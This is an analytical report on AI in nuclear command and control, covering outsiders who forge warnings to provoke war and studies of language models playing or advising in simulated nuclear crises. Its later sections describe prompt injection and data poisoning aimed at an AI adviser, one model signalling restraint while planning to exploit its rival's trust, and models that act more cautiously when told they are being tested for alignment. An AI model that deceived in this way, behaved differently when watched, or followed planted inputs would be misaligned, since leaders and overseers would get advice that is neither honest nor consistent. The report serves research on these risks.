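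Johnson also says that interfering with command systems is easier than acquiring a nuclear weapon, and cites a 2009 study for an international commission on non-proliferation and disarmament that reached a similar view. But he acknowledges that experts consider it extremely unlikely that a terrorist group could build or steal a bomb, so interference could be much easier than that and still be beyond nearly everyone.

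### Four steps, and where each can fail

To succeed, a deceiver must complete four steps. The false signal must reach a channel that leaders trust, pass their cross-checks, lead them to blame the rival, and prompt them to act before anyone corrects the mistake. If *p*₁ is the probability of the first step, and *p*₂, *p*₃ and *p*₄ are the probabilities of each later step once the earlier ones have succeeded, the attempt succeeds with probability *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃*p*₄.

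In its simplest form, the sceptics' case is that if each of the four steps has a 1 in 10 chance, only 1 attempt in 10,000 works. But if a crisis raises each chance to 3 in 10, about 1 attempt in 120 works, which is 81 times as many. These numbers are invented, but they show how the sceptics can be right about an ordinary week and too confident about a crisis, when the same fear makes leaders more ready to believe a warning, blame the rival and act quickly.

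Early-warning satellites and radars use closed military networks. Johnson accepts in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, a shorter version of his argument published by the Modern War Institute, that attacking these systems is probably beyond opportunistic or unsophisticated groups, though he expects AI to make it easier. Public media are far easier to reach. In one of his fictional scenarios, an outsider floods social media with false satellite images and location data showing State A moving its mobile missile launchers. State B cannot verify the information, but its generals press for action and it strikes first.

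Johnson classes this scenario as an attack on early warning, although nobody in it interferes with a warning sensor. A sceptic would ask why State B would start a war over pictures from the internet instead of checking the launchers with its own satellites. Another of his scenarios partly answers this. State-backed hackers make a fake video of State B's commanders plotting a first strike and leak it into the AI system that State C uses to collect and analyse intelligence. An anonymous clip could then reach a minister as an intelligence finding, much as AI assistants in Eurasia Review's example pass on an invented missile strike without the label that marked it as an exercise.

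In 1979, officers dismissed a convincing false attack warning because satellites and radars did not confirm it. Johnson writes that nuclear command systems have so much redundancy that one technical failure is less threatening than several at once, with a malfunction in one system causing alarms in others. A deceiver would have to cause such a combination to get past the cross-checks. With warning sensors, this probably means finding a point they share, such as the software that combines their data.

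When the second source is public media, the deceiver can forge it too. In 2014, residents of a Louisiana parish received a false text alert about toxic fumes from an explosion at a chemical plant. Fake news outlets spread the story, and someone posted a video of a supposed Islamic State fighter beside footage of an explosion, so a resident who looked for confirmation would have found it. The hoax predates today's generative AI, which makes such false confirmation easier to produce. Johnson suggests that governments could use social media as an independent check on their own crisis assessments, but that would help only if the deceiver had not already planted false reports there.

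**Blaming the rival.** A false radar track of missiles rising from a rival's territory clearly implicates that rival, but after a cyberattack or an explosion the victim has to work out who was responsible. Johnson argues that leaders in a crisis already expect the worst from their opponent and are less likely to insist on careful attribution. Investigators may still find the real culprit, and the accused state will deny involvement, but its denials would carry little weight if the group responsible falsely announced that the rival had approved the attack.

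He also describes a "double-sided catalytic attack", in which the outsider deceives both states and each blames the other. If fooling either side is enough to start the fighting, this roughly doubles the outsider's chances. But it also means that either government could discover the deception and warn the other.

**Time to correct a false warning.** Johnson accepts that escalation in his scenarios could be averted if software exposed the fake, or if State A reassured State B through diplomats or a private channel. A state whose submarines would survive a first strike also has no military need to fire within minutes. But Johnson writes that NORAD operators have less than three minutes to assess a warning and decide whether to authorise a nuclear response. This overstates the time pressure on the United States, where only the president can authorise a response. Three minutes is about the time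 for a first assessment, and in 1979 the duty officers took nearly six minutes to reject the false alarm. The time pressure is still real, particularly between neighbours such as India and Pakistan, where missiles would arrive much sooner.

The deceived state's action could also be something short of a launch, such as raising the alert level of its nuclear forces. Its rival's satellites would then show real preparations, which the rival's officers could confirm with other sensors. From that point the crisis would no longer depend on the forgery, and exposing the forgery might not end it.

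AI helps a deceiver with some of these steps more than others. It makes fabricated media easier to produce and corroborate, but helps much less with getting a false missile track into two closed sensor networks at once. Sceptics are therefore more convincing about forged missile attacks than about attempts to make an existing crisis worse.

### The four worlds of April 2025

On 10 April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), which had run BOUNDAR(ies), held a one-day workshop in Washington on AI in nuclear command for more than 60 officials, technical experts and members of civil society. According to IST's *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields* (2025), the participants included the Pentagon's director for NC3, a former commander of STRATCOM, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Palantir.

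The designers, Sylvia Mishra, Christian Steins, Philip Reiner and Doug Randall, started from two uncertainties: how far states would build AI into nuclear command, and what international rules would govern it. From these they wrote four worlds for the groups to discuss.

| World | AI in nuclear command | International rules | Error or manipulation in the scenario text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stability Zone | Deep but regulated | A declaration by all nuclear-armed states except North Korea and Israel, with separate North Korean assurances | Past near misses caused by AI errors, with no deceiver |
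| AI Arms Race | Rapid, including targeting | None | Cyberattacks that manipulate targeting software, and information operations that erode trust in command |
| Human-Controlled Stability | Support tasks such as logistics and maintenance | Declarations and reporting, hard to verify | Past false-flag drone attacks in crises over Taiwan and Ukraine |
| Asymmetric Instability | Cautious in the United States and China, aggressive in Russia, Pakistan and North Korea | Weak and unenforceable | Spoofing of and intrusion into hastily built systems |

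The false-flag drones, sent to put the blame on someone else, come closest to catalytic escalation. The scenario text mentions them only in passing, as one of the shocks that had exposed how brittle AI systems were under pressure. It leaves out who sent them, whom the victims blamed and how the victims responded.

Even so, the example shows how an outsider could avoid the two hardest steps. A drone that explodes over a naval base is real, so radar, cameras and witnesses would all confirm the explosion. The rule that two kinds of sensor must confirm an attack gives no protection here, because the deception is only about who sent the drone.

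Spoofing becomes a risk in the fourth world, where Russia, Pakistan and North Korea have built AI into warning and target selection quickly and with few checks. The designers describe these systems as highly vulnerable to intrusion and false signals, and several have already raised false alarms or misclassified threats. But the text does not attribute any of these alarms to an attacker, so they are accidents rather than cases of deception.

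IST chose the three reckless states for the story, and cautions that the scenarios are hypothetical and ["should not be viewed as fact"](). 

*The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) describes Pakistan's official position as one of restraint and notes that the country has warned the UN General Assembly about AI in nuclear weapon systems.

The designers also decided how governments react to a near miss. In the first world, close calls push leaders to cooperate, and in the third they persuade states to keep AI out of most nuclear work. In the fourth, false alarms do not make the reckless states any more careful. Each reaction is believable, but one of the main reasons to run an exercise is to learn which is more likely.

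Participants worked through 18 questions about how their world might come about by 2030, what its risks were and which safeguards would help. They did not play leaders or make moves. They then considered three functions. The questions on strategic warning dealt with detection and response times, false positives and overreliance on AI-generated intelligence. Those on adaptive targeting dealt with deterrence and safeguards against miscalculation, and those on decision support dealt with human oversight and control of escalation.

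Question nine was about how non-state actors could influence the world under discussion. Like question eight, it has an asterisk with no explanation in the handout, so it may have been optional. Participants were also asked not to "fight the scenario". That is a normal request in a workshop with little time, but anyone who doubted that false-flag drones could push nuclear powers towards war would have gone against the instructions by pressing the point.

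### What participants concluded

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) published its main account of the results eight months later. *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025) lists three takeaways. The first is that strategic stability depends on human control, transparency and shared definitions. The second is that policymakers, soldiers and engineers urgently need wargames designed for AI in nuclear command, to test decision-support tools under stress. The third is that no existing framework credibly covers the certification and verification of military AI, let alone AI in NC3.

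None of the three sentences mentions deception, false flags or outsiders. The 60 experts who took part may well have discussed these, since three sentences cannot cover a day's conversation. But neither this account nor the one IST published in April 2025 includes any answers to question nine or any tally of opinions. The false-flag drones and the spoofed systems therefore remain assumptions of the scenario writers rather than findings of the participants.

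The call for wargames is the most useful takeaway for this subject because it implies that discussion had not settled how decision-makers would behave.

In the April account, Reiner, who heads IST, said that NC3 operators are reluctant to adopt powerful new tools because they distrust the tools and doubt the quality of the data. He was describing IST's wider work as well as the workshop. If he is right about operators, the people who receive a forged warning at the second step would be suspicious, which supports the sceptics.

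### Other exercises and written scenarios

In an Atlantic Council workshop on a related problem, participants considered an imagined mass attack on the Baltic region by AI-enabled drones and ranked possible responses by how escalatory they seemed. The study concluded that military AI would not make states more likely to use tailored nuclear weapons, which might disable an opponent's AI with an electromagnetic pulse. It found that the choice of target, the physical damage and the casualties mattered instead.

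Neither of the workshop's two key findings concerns deception. Still, if damage and deaths drive escalation, an outsider trying to provoke it would probably achieve more with a real attack under a false flag than with a fabricated video. The evidence is expert judgement about a known attack, so it is suggestive at most.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) held another scenario exercise in Geneva on 18 February 2026, with diplomats, policy experts and technologists. The subject was nuclear crisis communications and emerging technologies, according to IST's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026). This is relevant to the fourth step because a state falsely accused of an attack needs a way to reach its accuser in time.

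Herb Lin's essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation* uses three hypothetical cases. According to the Bulletin's summary (2026), they concern AI that shapes perceptions, contaminates intelligence and disrupts the signals nuclear-armed states send one another. Nazir and Imtiaz report that one case is a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, which have few channels of communication and no shared basis of intelligence.

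Lin's work consists of stories, though Nazir and Imtiaz call it a study, which might suggest that someone observed these events in a simulation. In a story, the author decides whether the leaders believe the fake. Johnson's scenarios have the same limit, including his suggestion that a propaganda campaign after a terrorist attack could set India and Pakistan against each other.

A game could test much of this. Two teams would play the rivals, and a hidden outsider would send both of them fabricated reports. Other pairs of teams would play the same crisis without the outsider. The organisers would record whether each team checked the reports, whom it blamed and what it had done by the time a correction arrived. They could also vary how late the correction came. This would give estimates for the second, third and fourth steps. The first step would remain an assumption, because the organisers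 would deliver the false reports themselves.

CSIS, Schneider and colleagues and IST have not described a game of this kind. Governments may have run one in secret.

### A fake threat in 2016

The clearest case of a false report reaching a senior official in a nuclear-armed state dates from 2016, when a site called AWD News reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear-armed state too. Israel's defence ministry then said the report was fictitious.

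The story got surprisingly far through the four steps. It reached a minister, he apparently did not check it with anyone who could have corrected him, and he took the threat to be Israel's. He issued a public warning before the correction, but there is no sign that Pakistan changed the readiness of its nuclear forces.

Johnson calls the episode a tit-for-tat exchange and treats it as a modern form of catalytic war. The events he describes are milder, consisting of one threat and one denial between countries that were not in a military crisis. He does not report who ran the site or whether they wanted a conflict, and he does not attribute the story to AI. An ordinary false article was enough to fool a minister, so AI may add less at this step than people expect. It would contribute more by supplying the recordings and images that a more careful minister might ask to see.

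A minister's tweet is also very different from a nuclear order. The officers and advisers who would assess a real threat have other information, and a government has more reason to consult them before moving forces than before replying to an insult.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

The four-day conflict of May 2025 would be a much better test, because two nuclear-armed states were already fighting. Nazir and Imtiaz write that AI-generated audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert spread on social media in the hours after Indian strikes on 10 May. Fabricated satellite images of destroyed airfields circulated at the same time.

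This striking claim has weak support. Nazir and Imtiaz wrote their commentary more than a year later, and their source is an article on the website Modern Diplomacy, not a forensic analysis of the recording or a statement from either government. They do not identify the commander, estimate how many people heard the audio or name anyone who believed it. They also give no evidence that it reached Indian or Pakistani decision-makers. The Irregular Warfare Center, a US defence body, published the commentary with a notice that it does not represent official views.

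Until someone verifies the recording, the case shows at most that plausible nuclear disinformation circulated during a real conflict. Nazir and Imtiaz argue that the disinformation could easily have led to a longer war and possibly a direct nuclear confrontation, but they report no evidence that the recording affected either side's conduct.

They also argue that disinformation can work without being believed, if it creates enough uncertainty to make caution look weak. This could be true of public opinion. Indian leaders might have had intelligence showing no unusual activity at Pakistani nuclear sites and known that the audio was false, while voters who believed it demanded a response. Such a deception would not need to pass through a trusted channel or survive the government's cross-checks. According to the Modern War Institute article, research suggests that whether people accept a fake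 depends largely on their existing beliefs, so they can accept even one that is easily debunked.

But uncertainty can also slow leaders down. Players in the 2019 CSIS exercises asked for more information when the situation was unclear. Nazir and Imtiaz offer no evidence that leaders in May 2025 felt pressure to act faster.

Researchers could settle much of this by tracing when the recording first appeared, which officials or broadcasters repeated it, and when someone first exposed it. They would find it harder to establish whether leaders took it seriously, because the two governments would have to reveal what advisers told those leaders during the fighting.

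Nuclear disinformation has also circulated outside crises. The Modern War Institute article describes what it calls a deepfake video, which spread on Russian social media in 2017 with the claim that an American B-52 had accidentally dropped a dummy nuclear bomb on a building in Lithuania. A false report of an accident is much less dangerous than a false alert in wartime because it gives nobody a reason to fire first.

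### How many outsiders could do it

Lin points out that language models require far less expertise than earlier methods of producing false content, so more outsiders could use them to corrupt public information.

Official statistics are a poor guide to how far AI has spread the ability to mount a serious cyberattack. According to an article in Lawfare (2026), the US government has no systematic way to tell whether an attack resulted from new AI capabilities or from conventional methods. A rise in attacks would therefore not show that AI had caused it, and a flat total could hide a growing share of AI-enabled attacks.

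Tests of AI models can show what a system achieves when testers use it, but not how many hostile groups have access to one as good, or the patience to prepare an attack on a closed military network. The Lawfare article predicts that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, will make attacks faster and more widespread. Agents can also help defenders detect intrusions and respond sooner, but the article predicts that attackers will adopt them faster because attackers are more willing to take risks and accept collateral damage.

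The risk to nuclear command depends heavily on whether AI makes more people slightly dangerous or a few people much more dangerous. Suppose ten groups each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing all four steps. If AI adds 90 novices who each have a 1 in a million chance, the total risk rises by only 9 per cent. If it makes those novices as good as the original ten, the risk rises tenfold. Counting the people who can now attempt some kind of cyberattack would give the same number in both cases.

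A wider group of skilled attackers would also make it harder to know whom to blame. Investigators have often treated great skill as a sign that a state was responsible. Suppose that states carried out 95 of every 100 intrusions of a certain quality, and that AI then allowed non-state attackers to carry out as many as states do. Leaders relying on past experience would still be 95 per cent confident that a state was behind the next intrusion, when the true probability was 50 per cent. In a crisis, they would almost certainly suspect the rival state.

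Governments that understood the change would be slower to accuse each other, which would help against a false flag. This caution would also help a state that really had broken into its rival's nuclear command, because that state could plausibly blame someone else.

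## Language models as players and advisers in simulated nuclear crises, 2024 to 2026

If a government's leaders take advice from a language model, someone can mislead them by steering the model. Anyone who can edit the model's standing instructions or set its goal can change its advice. An outsider who can do neither can still try to plant a false or hostile passage in the documents it reads. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes how such text can control a model's output and finds that the attacks have become more practical because they depend less on inside knowledge of the model.

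The evidence on how such advice might change comes from simulated crises, and in most of them the model plays the leader. A model that chooses a nuclear strike as leader would probably also recommend one as an adviser, but this is an assumption.

### The first games, 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. In each simulation, one model played all eight invented countries. Over 14 simulated days, each country chose from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack, and a model described the consequences after each day. The simulations began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis, and the researchers ran each one ten times.

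All five models escalated early, often suddenly and unpredictably, though they rarely used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base was the worst, and it was the only one not trained to give answers that human raters prefer. No people played the same game, so the study could not show whether human leaders would have done better.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared national security experts with language models in the same two-move game about a crisis between the United States and China. Players had 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear. The experts and models agreed on about half of the actions. On the rest, the models differed systematically from the experts and from one another, and some of their choices were more aggressive.

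The models' aggressiveness also depended on how the researchers asked. Simulating a discussion among a team's players gave different results from asking directly what the team would do, and the simulated players hardly responded to one another. Describing the players' backgrounds to the model did not reproduce the differences that such backgrounds make among people, so an official who told a model to answer as a cautious general would have little reason to think that a real one would give the same answer.

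### Kenneth Payne's tournament

The most detailed simulation is in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Payne, of King's College London, had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had the better nuclear arsenal and State Beta the larger army. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

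Every turn had three steps. The model first reflected on the crisis, its rival's credibility and its own ability to judge them. It then forecast the rival's next move. Finally, it announced an intention, which Payne calls the signal, and chose an action, which did not have to match. The model had 30 actions to choose from, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. It saw a description of each action but not the number Payne used to rank it. The model's text from each step went into its prompt for the next.

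Both sides moved at the same time. Nuclear-level moves carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of accidental escalation beyond what the model had chosen, and the rival never learned that the escalation was accidental.

In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached tactical nuclear use, meaning limited strikes on military targets. In 76 per cent, at least one side reached strategic threats, such as targeting the other's cities and demanding surrender. A side reached full strategic nuclear war three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because an accident pushed GPT-5.2 past the option it had picked. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing. The mildest move a model made was to return all forces to their starting positions, which accounted for about 7 per cent of choices.

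| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached strategic threats | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Actions that matched its signal | 72% | 50% | 75% |
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

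The 95 per cent figure is easy to misread because it is a share of games, each of which contained many choices. If each of *n* independent choices in a game has probability *p* of being a nuclear strike, the chance of at least one strike is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In Payne's games, the two players together made about 31 choices on average. In a game of that length, a 2 per cent chance of a strike at each choice would produce at least one strike nearly half the time, and a 9 per cent chance would do so 95 per cent of the time. The figure may also be slightly too high, because it includes every action ranked at or above a limited strike, and two of those actions are threats.

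Real crises, like Payne's games, involve many decisions. Nuclear use rarely ended the fighting in those games. After one side reached the tactical nuclear level, its rival de-escalated 18 per cent of the time by one of his counts and 14 per cent by another.

**Deception.** At the lowest levels of escalation, 84 per cent of Claude's actions matched what it had announced. At the middle levels, which included the first nuclear moves, 70 per cent went further than announced, and at the highest levels 60 per cent did. Accidents were much too rare to explain these mismatches. Payne concludes that Claude built trust in order to exploit it. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), his summary for general readers, quotes a passage in which the model planned to take advantage of its rival's expectation of restraint.

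Payne's account is inconsistent about whether a rival could read a signal before making its own move. He describes signals in one appendix as a way to communicate within the turn, but writes in another that they became visible only on the following turn. If the second description is right, a false signal could work only through the reputation it created, because the rival would see it too late to be misled about the move it accompanied.

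Reputation alone badly misled the models. In one game, after GPT-5.2 had held back for 18 turns, Gemini forecast that it would make an all-out conventional effort. GPT-5.2 instead chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into strategic nuclear war. In another game, Gemini wrote that its rival's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real attack, but still forecast another threat rather than an attack. A state could exploit this weakness in a rival's AI adviser through public behavior that taught the adviser to expect restraint, without breaking into any computer system.

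In nine games, the models were told only that play would stop after 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at that point won. GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A difference this large would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. Its average action rose from 78 to 200 on Payne's scale, which runs from −95 to 1,000. Claude's average rose by only 11 points and Gemini's fell by 3, so Claude did much worse with deadlines mainly because GPT-5.2 escalated more.

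Payne suggests that training had given GPT-5.2 a strong preference for restraint, which it abandoned when restraint meant certain defeat. He acknowledges that he cannot confirm this from outside OpenAI. He also cannot fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the stories. The games without a deadline were about alliances and rising powers, while those with one included a threatened first strike and an enemy plot to overthrow the government, threats that might make any player more aggressive.

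If deadlines were the cause, the result is worrying for nuclear warning, where leaders may have 15 to 30 minutes or less to decide. A forged warning of incoming missiles would also create a deadline. A model could then pass a test with no time limit and still behave dangerously under a deadline.

### A false alarm inside the game

One of Payne's scenarios is close to a test of false warning, although he did not design it as one. In the briefing for the first-strike crisis, the model reads that its opponent is preparing a massive nuclear attack, that intelligence agencies have "high confidence" in this, and that the side that strikes first will probably survive. Payne describes different briefings for the two sides in some other scenarios but not in this one, so both models apparently received the same warning, though neither had done anything to justify it when the game began.

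Gemini chose strategic nuclear war on the fourth turn of its game against GPT-5.2. Part of its explanation, that "the window for preemptive action is closing", repeats a sentence from the briefing almost word for word. But the explanation also cited GPT-5.2's actions on earlier turns, so by then the false warning had helped create some real evidence.

Claude, playing against Gemini in the same scenario, began by returning its forces to their starting positions. It explained that confidence in the intelligence was only moderate, "with significant gaps", and that acting on a mistake could cause the attack it feared. The quoted phrase came from a standing description of its country's intelligence, and that description contradicted the urgent report. The officers of November 1979 also rejected a false warning of attack because another source contradicted it. In the simulation, a forger who could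 edit both the description and the report would have removed the contradiction.

Each reaction occurred in a single game, which shows only that both are possible. A model's stated reasons are also imperfect evidence of what caused its choice, because they sometimes omit the cue that changed its answer.

### How far the rules produced the result

Payne's scoring rewarded escalation. After each turn, the side that had taken the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead ended the game. A concession would have widened the gap and lost territory. Strategic threats counted for much less unless either side had already used a nuclear weapon, which gave both a further reason to use one. The models did not see the numerical ranks, but they saw the results of every earlier turn and could learn from them. Some briefings also encouraged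 escalation directly, such as one that said success required "decisive nuclear action".

League and Dawson (2026), writing in War on the Rocks, ran a game without these pressures. Two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, had a long-standing border dispute, and the models playing them set their own aims and described their moves freely. In the first version, they carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and both sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Nuclear weapons were not used until the third version, in which Red had an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms.

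League and Dawson suggest that the game's goals cause the escalation, not the models' disposition. They ran each version only a few times, and admit that these runs cannot settle the question. Unlike Payne's game, theirs left goals open and had no menu of moves, and they do not know which difference mattered.

Payne's models behaved very differently under the same briefing, so goals cannot be the whole explanation. In his alliance scenario, the game between Claude and Gemini escalated to a strategic nuclear threat within 16 turns. GPT-5.2 played the same scenario against itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. A government would therefore have to examine both the model it used and the goal it gave it.

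In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) make the more basic objection that games between models provide data about models and very little about how people would handle a nuclear crisis. They argue that wargames exist to study human judgement, including the experience and professional habits that players bring. Reddie helped design both SIGNAL and BOUNDAR(ies), which had human players. Panda and Reddie credit Payne with careful caveats and mainly criticise how others have interpreted his results.

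They are right about predicting human leaders. League and Dawson largely agree, though they would still call these games wargames, and they add that repetition does not remove a model's bias. Running one model a thousand times measures its behavior very precisely, but only a comparison with something else can show whether it is biased. The objection is weaker when the question is how an AI adviser might behave.

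Panda and Reddie also suggest that the models escalated because they learn about nuclear strategy from published work, which covers threats and resolve much more than de-escalation. They do not test this explanation, but they suggest that strategists should now consider what models will learn from their writing. If they are right that scholars can improve a model's advice through what they publish, a hostile government could try to make it worse in the same way. This would be a slow form of data poisoning, done in the open and without breaking into a network.

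### How much wording changes the answer

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the no-crisis version of the game by Rivera and colleagues with a small model, Mistral-7B. They added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800 words, asking the model to think privately about ways to de-escalate before it acted. The average escalation score fell by 57 per cent, from 6.37 to 2.76, and nuclear actions, already rare, disappeared. Asking the model to balance its objectives against the risk of provoking others cut the score by 28 per cent. Making its output less random cut the score by up to 48 per cent.

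Elbaum and Panter see this as good news and argue that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their method gives an official an easy way to make the advice calmer. But a very small part of the prompt controlled more than half of the escalation, so someone who deleted it would bring the escalation back. They tested one model and did not try wording that encouraged attack.

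Newer models are sensitive to wording too. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they would be, as a country's leader, to start a full-scale war. The question did not mention nuclear weapons. Chupilkin varied the chance of success, public support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost. Half of the 12,800 trials began with an added sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values.

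That sentence lowered average willingness from about 21 to 7 on a scale of 100, and every model became less willing. The chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but when it was included, civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12, mostly because success and public support counted for less. A ministry that told a model about the test could therefore approve it based on behaviour that would not appear in use.

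The effects in nuclear scenarios look smaller. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by CSIS and the company Scale AI, put 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. The models advised a named state on what to do. In the 76 crisis scenarios, they could recommend restraint, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force.

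Some prompts contained two extra sentences, which warned that the state's survival was at stake and raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The additions increased the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek's model, and by about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7. The other five models showed no significant change. All eight recommended actual nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of answers.

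The state being advised had a greater effect on the models' recommendations. On average, they recommended a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and the models sometimes cited them. They also summarise earlier research in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

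*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) used a dispute over the sovereignty of Greenland. Every model, including Claude Opus 4.7, the least escalatory, became more coercive when the scenario presented a live chance to acquire the territory. In some cases the models expressed harsher recommendations in legal and institutional language without inventing a pretext, so a reviewer looking only for lies could have missed the change.

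### From sensitivity to manipulation

If wording and goals change a model's advice, whoever controls the wording and goals can change the advice. This is an inference, because none of these experiments included an attacker. The researchers wrote the prompts, and most wanted to understand the models or make them less likely to escalate.

The inference from these experiments to real manipulation is strongest for people who can edit a model's instructions, such as a contractor, a disloyal official or an intruder. They could alter the instructions as the experimenters did, and the change might look innocent. Any government might write an objective to resolve a dispute on favourable terms, but nuclear use in League and Dawson's game followed the addition of such an objective.

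An outsider who can only influence what the model reads has a harder task. A forged report would have to reach the model, remain credible alongside its other sources, and push its answer in the intended direction. Jensen and colleagues' results suggest that alarming sentences alone often fail to change the answer as intended, since they had no significant effect on most of the models. An attacker who did not know which model a government used could not count on success.

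Tampering would be hard to detect because the models are so inconsistent even without it. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and in the crisis scenarios all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of prompts. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Advisers in a crisis might ask a question a few times, which is too few to reveal a small shift. If tampering raised the share of nuclear recommendations from 15 to 19 per cent, an auditor would need about 1,400 independent answers from the suspect system and as many from a clean one to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change.

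The same inconsistency allows manipulation without tampering. An official who wanted support for a strike could keep asking the model until it recommended one, then show the president only that answer.

### Planting false reports in the inputs

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing an attack on a model's inputs. They built 136 battlefield problems from conflicts since 1945, disguised the names and places, and gave the problems to nine models. In one test, they planted conflicting reports from apparently credible sources in the information the models received. They scored each recommendation from 0 to 1 for its choice of targets, use of resources, timing and protection of the model's own forces.

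Li and colleagues conclude that degraded information severely compromised the models' decisions. They count both missing facts and contradictory reports as degraded information, so the conclusion does not show how much harm the planted reports did on their own.

The test also differs greatly from an attempt to steer a nuclear decision. It used local battles and scored the quality of the advice, not whether the advice moved towards an action that an enemy wanted. Bad advice could mean either missing an opportunity or attacking without cause. Contradictory reports are a crude form of deception, since they give an alert reader a reason to doubt both. A careful forger would try to make the false reports agree with the rest, and the test does not show how the models would have coped with that.

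None of these studies gave the corrupted advice to human leaders. Lamparth and colleagues had people and models play the same game but did not have the models advise the people. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers and recommended that future studies examine whether a model's tendencies change the decisions of the people who use it.

The effect on leaders' decisions could be much smaller than the effect on the model's recommendations. If leaders followed one recommendation in four and otherwise decided as they would have anyway, an 8-point rise in nuclear recommendations would raise nuclear decisions by about 2 points. Leaders might follow more recommendations because of automation bias, or fewer because they distrust machines. The calculation leaves out any influence the model had earlier, when staff drew up the list of options.

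## Safeguards proposed and adopted, 2023 to 2026

Nobody has measured how well any safeguard works, because none of the simulations with language models tested a defence and no exercise with human players compared teams with and without one. We can still judge a safeguard by which of the four routes to harm it would block: leaders believing a false alarm, dismissing a real one, becoming unable to decide, or handing over authority because they fear losing control. Governments have mostly promised that no machine will decide on its own to use nuclear weapons. That promise blocks one form of delegation but leaves the other routes open.

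### Confidence-building measures

Confidence-building measures are steps, such as a declaration or a hotline, that lower the risk of states misreading each other. Wehsener and colleagues built their 2023 proposals for IST around these measures because they saw little prospect of a full arms control treaty. Governments were unlikely to negotiate one because they were still unsure what they would gain or lose from AI. It was also unclear whether a treaty should limit the technology itself or particular uses of it.

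The proposals fall into four groups: limits on the use of AI in weapons and nuclear command, shared standards for testing and responsible use, better crisis communication, and training. Wehsener and colleagues rank the versions of each measure by how much effort and international collaboration they require. The lowest is usually a public statement by one official. For limits on AI in nuclear command, they cite Shanahan's statement that the United States would not build a Dead Hand with AI. National declarations, bilateral commitments and UN working groups are in the middle, and a multilateral agreement is the highest.

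The least demanding safeguard against data poisoning is an official announcement that a department will work with private companies to detect and respond to attacks. With more effort, states could adopt a norm against poisoning safety-critical data, agree on defensive standards, or help one another detect poisoning. The most demanding option is a multilateral agreement on security standards.

Safeguards that take more effort on this scale do not necessarily give more protection. If the department in the low-end example found and removed poisoned data in its own warning software, it could prevent a false alarm without any foreign government's help. A norm against poisoning is easy to declare but very hard to verify, since anyone who breaks it will do so secretly. It would not restrain a third party that wanted a war, and it might not restrain the rivals either, because teams in the hacking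 game used their exploit most in the severe crisis, when restraint mattered most. A norm could even make an intrusion more alarming, because a victim who found an intruder in data that both sides had declared off limits would have more reason to suspect preparations for an attack.

Shared testing standards would make false alarms less likely on both sides. A state gains when its rival's warning software works properly, but participants in the IST study worried that sharing too much about testing would also help the rival improve its other military systems. The technical participants thought states could agree on standards without revealing sensitive methods. One suggestion was zero-knowledge review, which uses cryptography to let an inspector confirm something about a program without seeing it. An inspector might use it to confirm that a rival was running the version that had passed an agreed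 test, although this would not reveal a backdoor that the test had missed.

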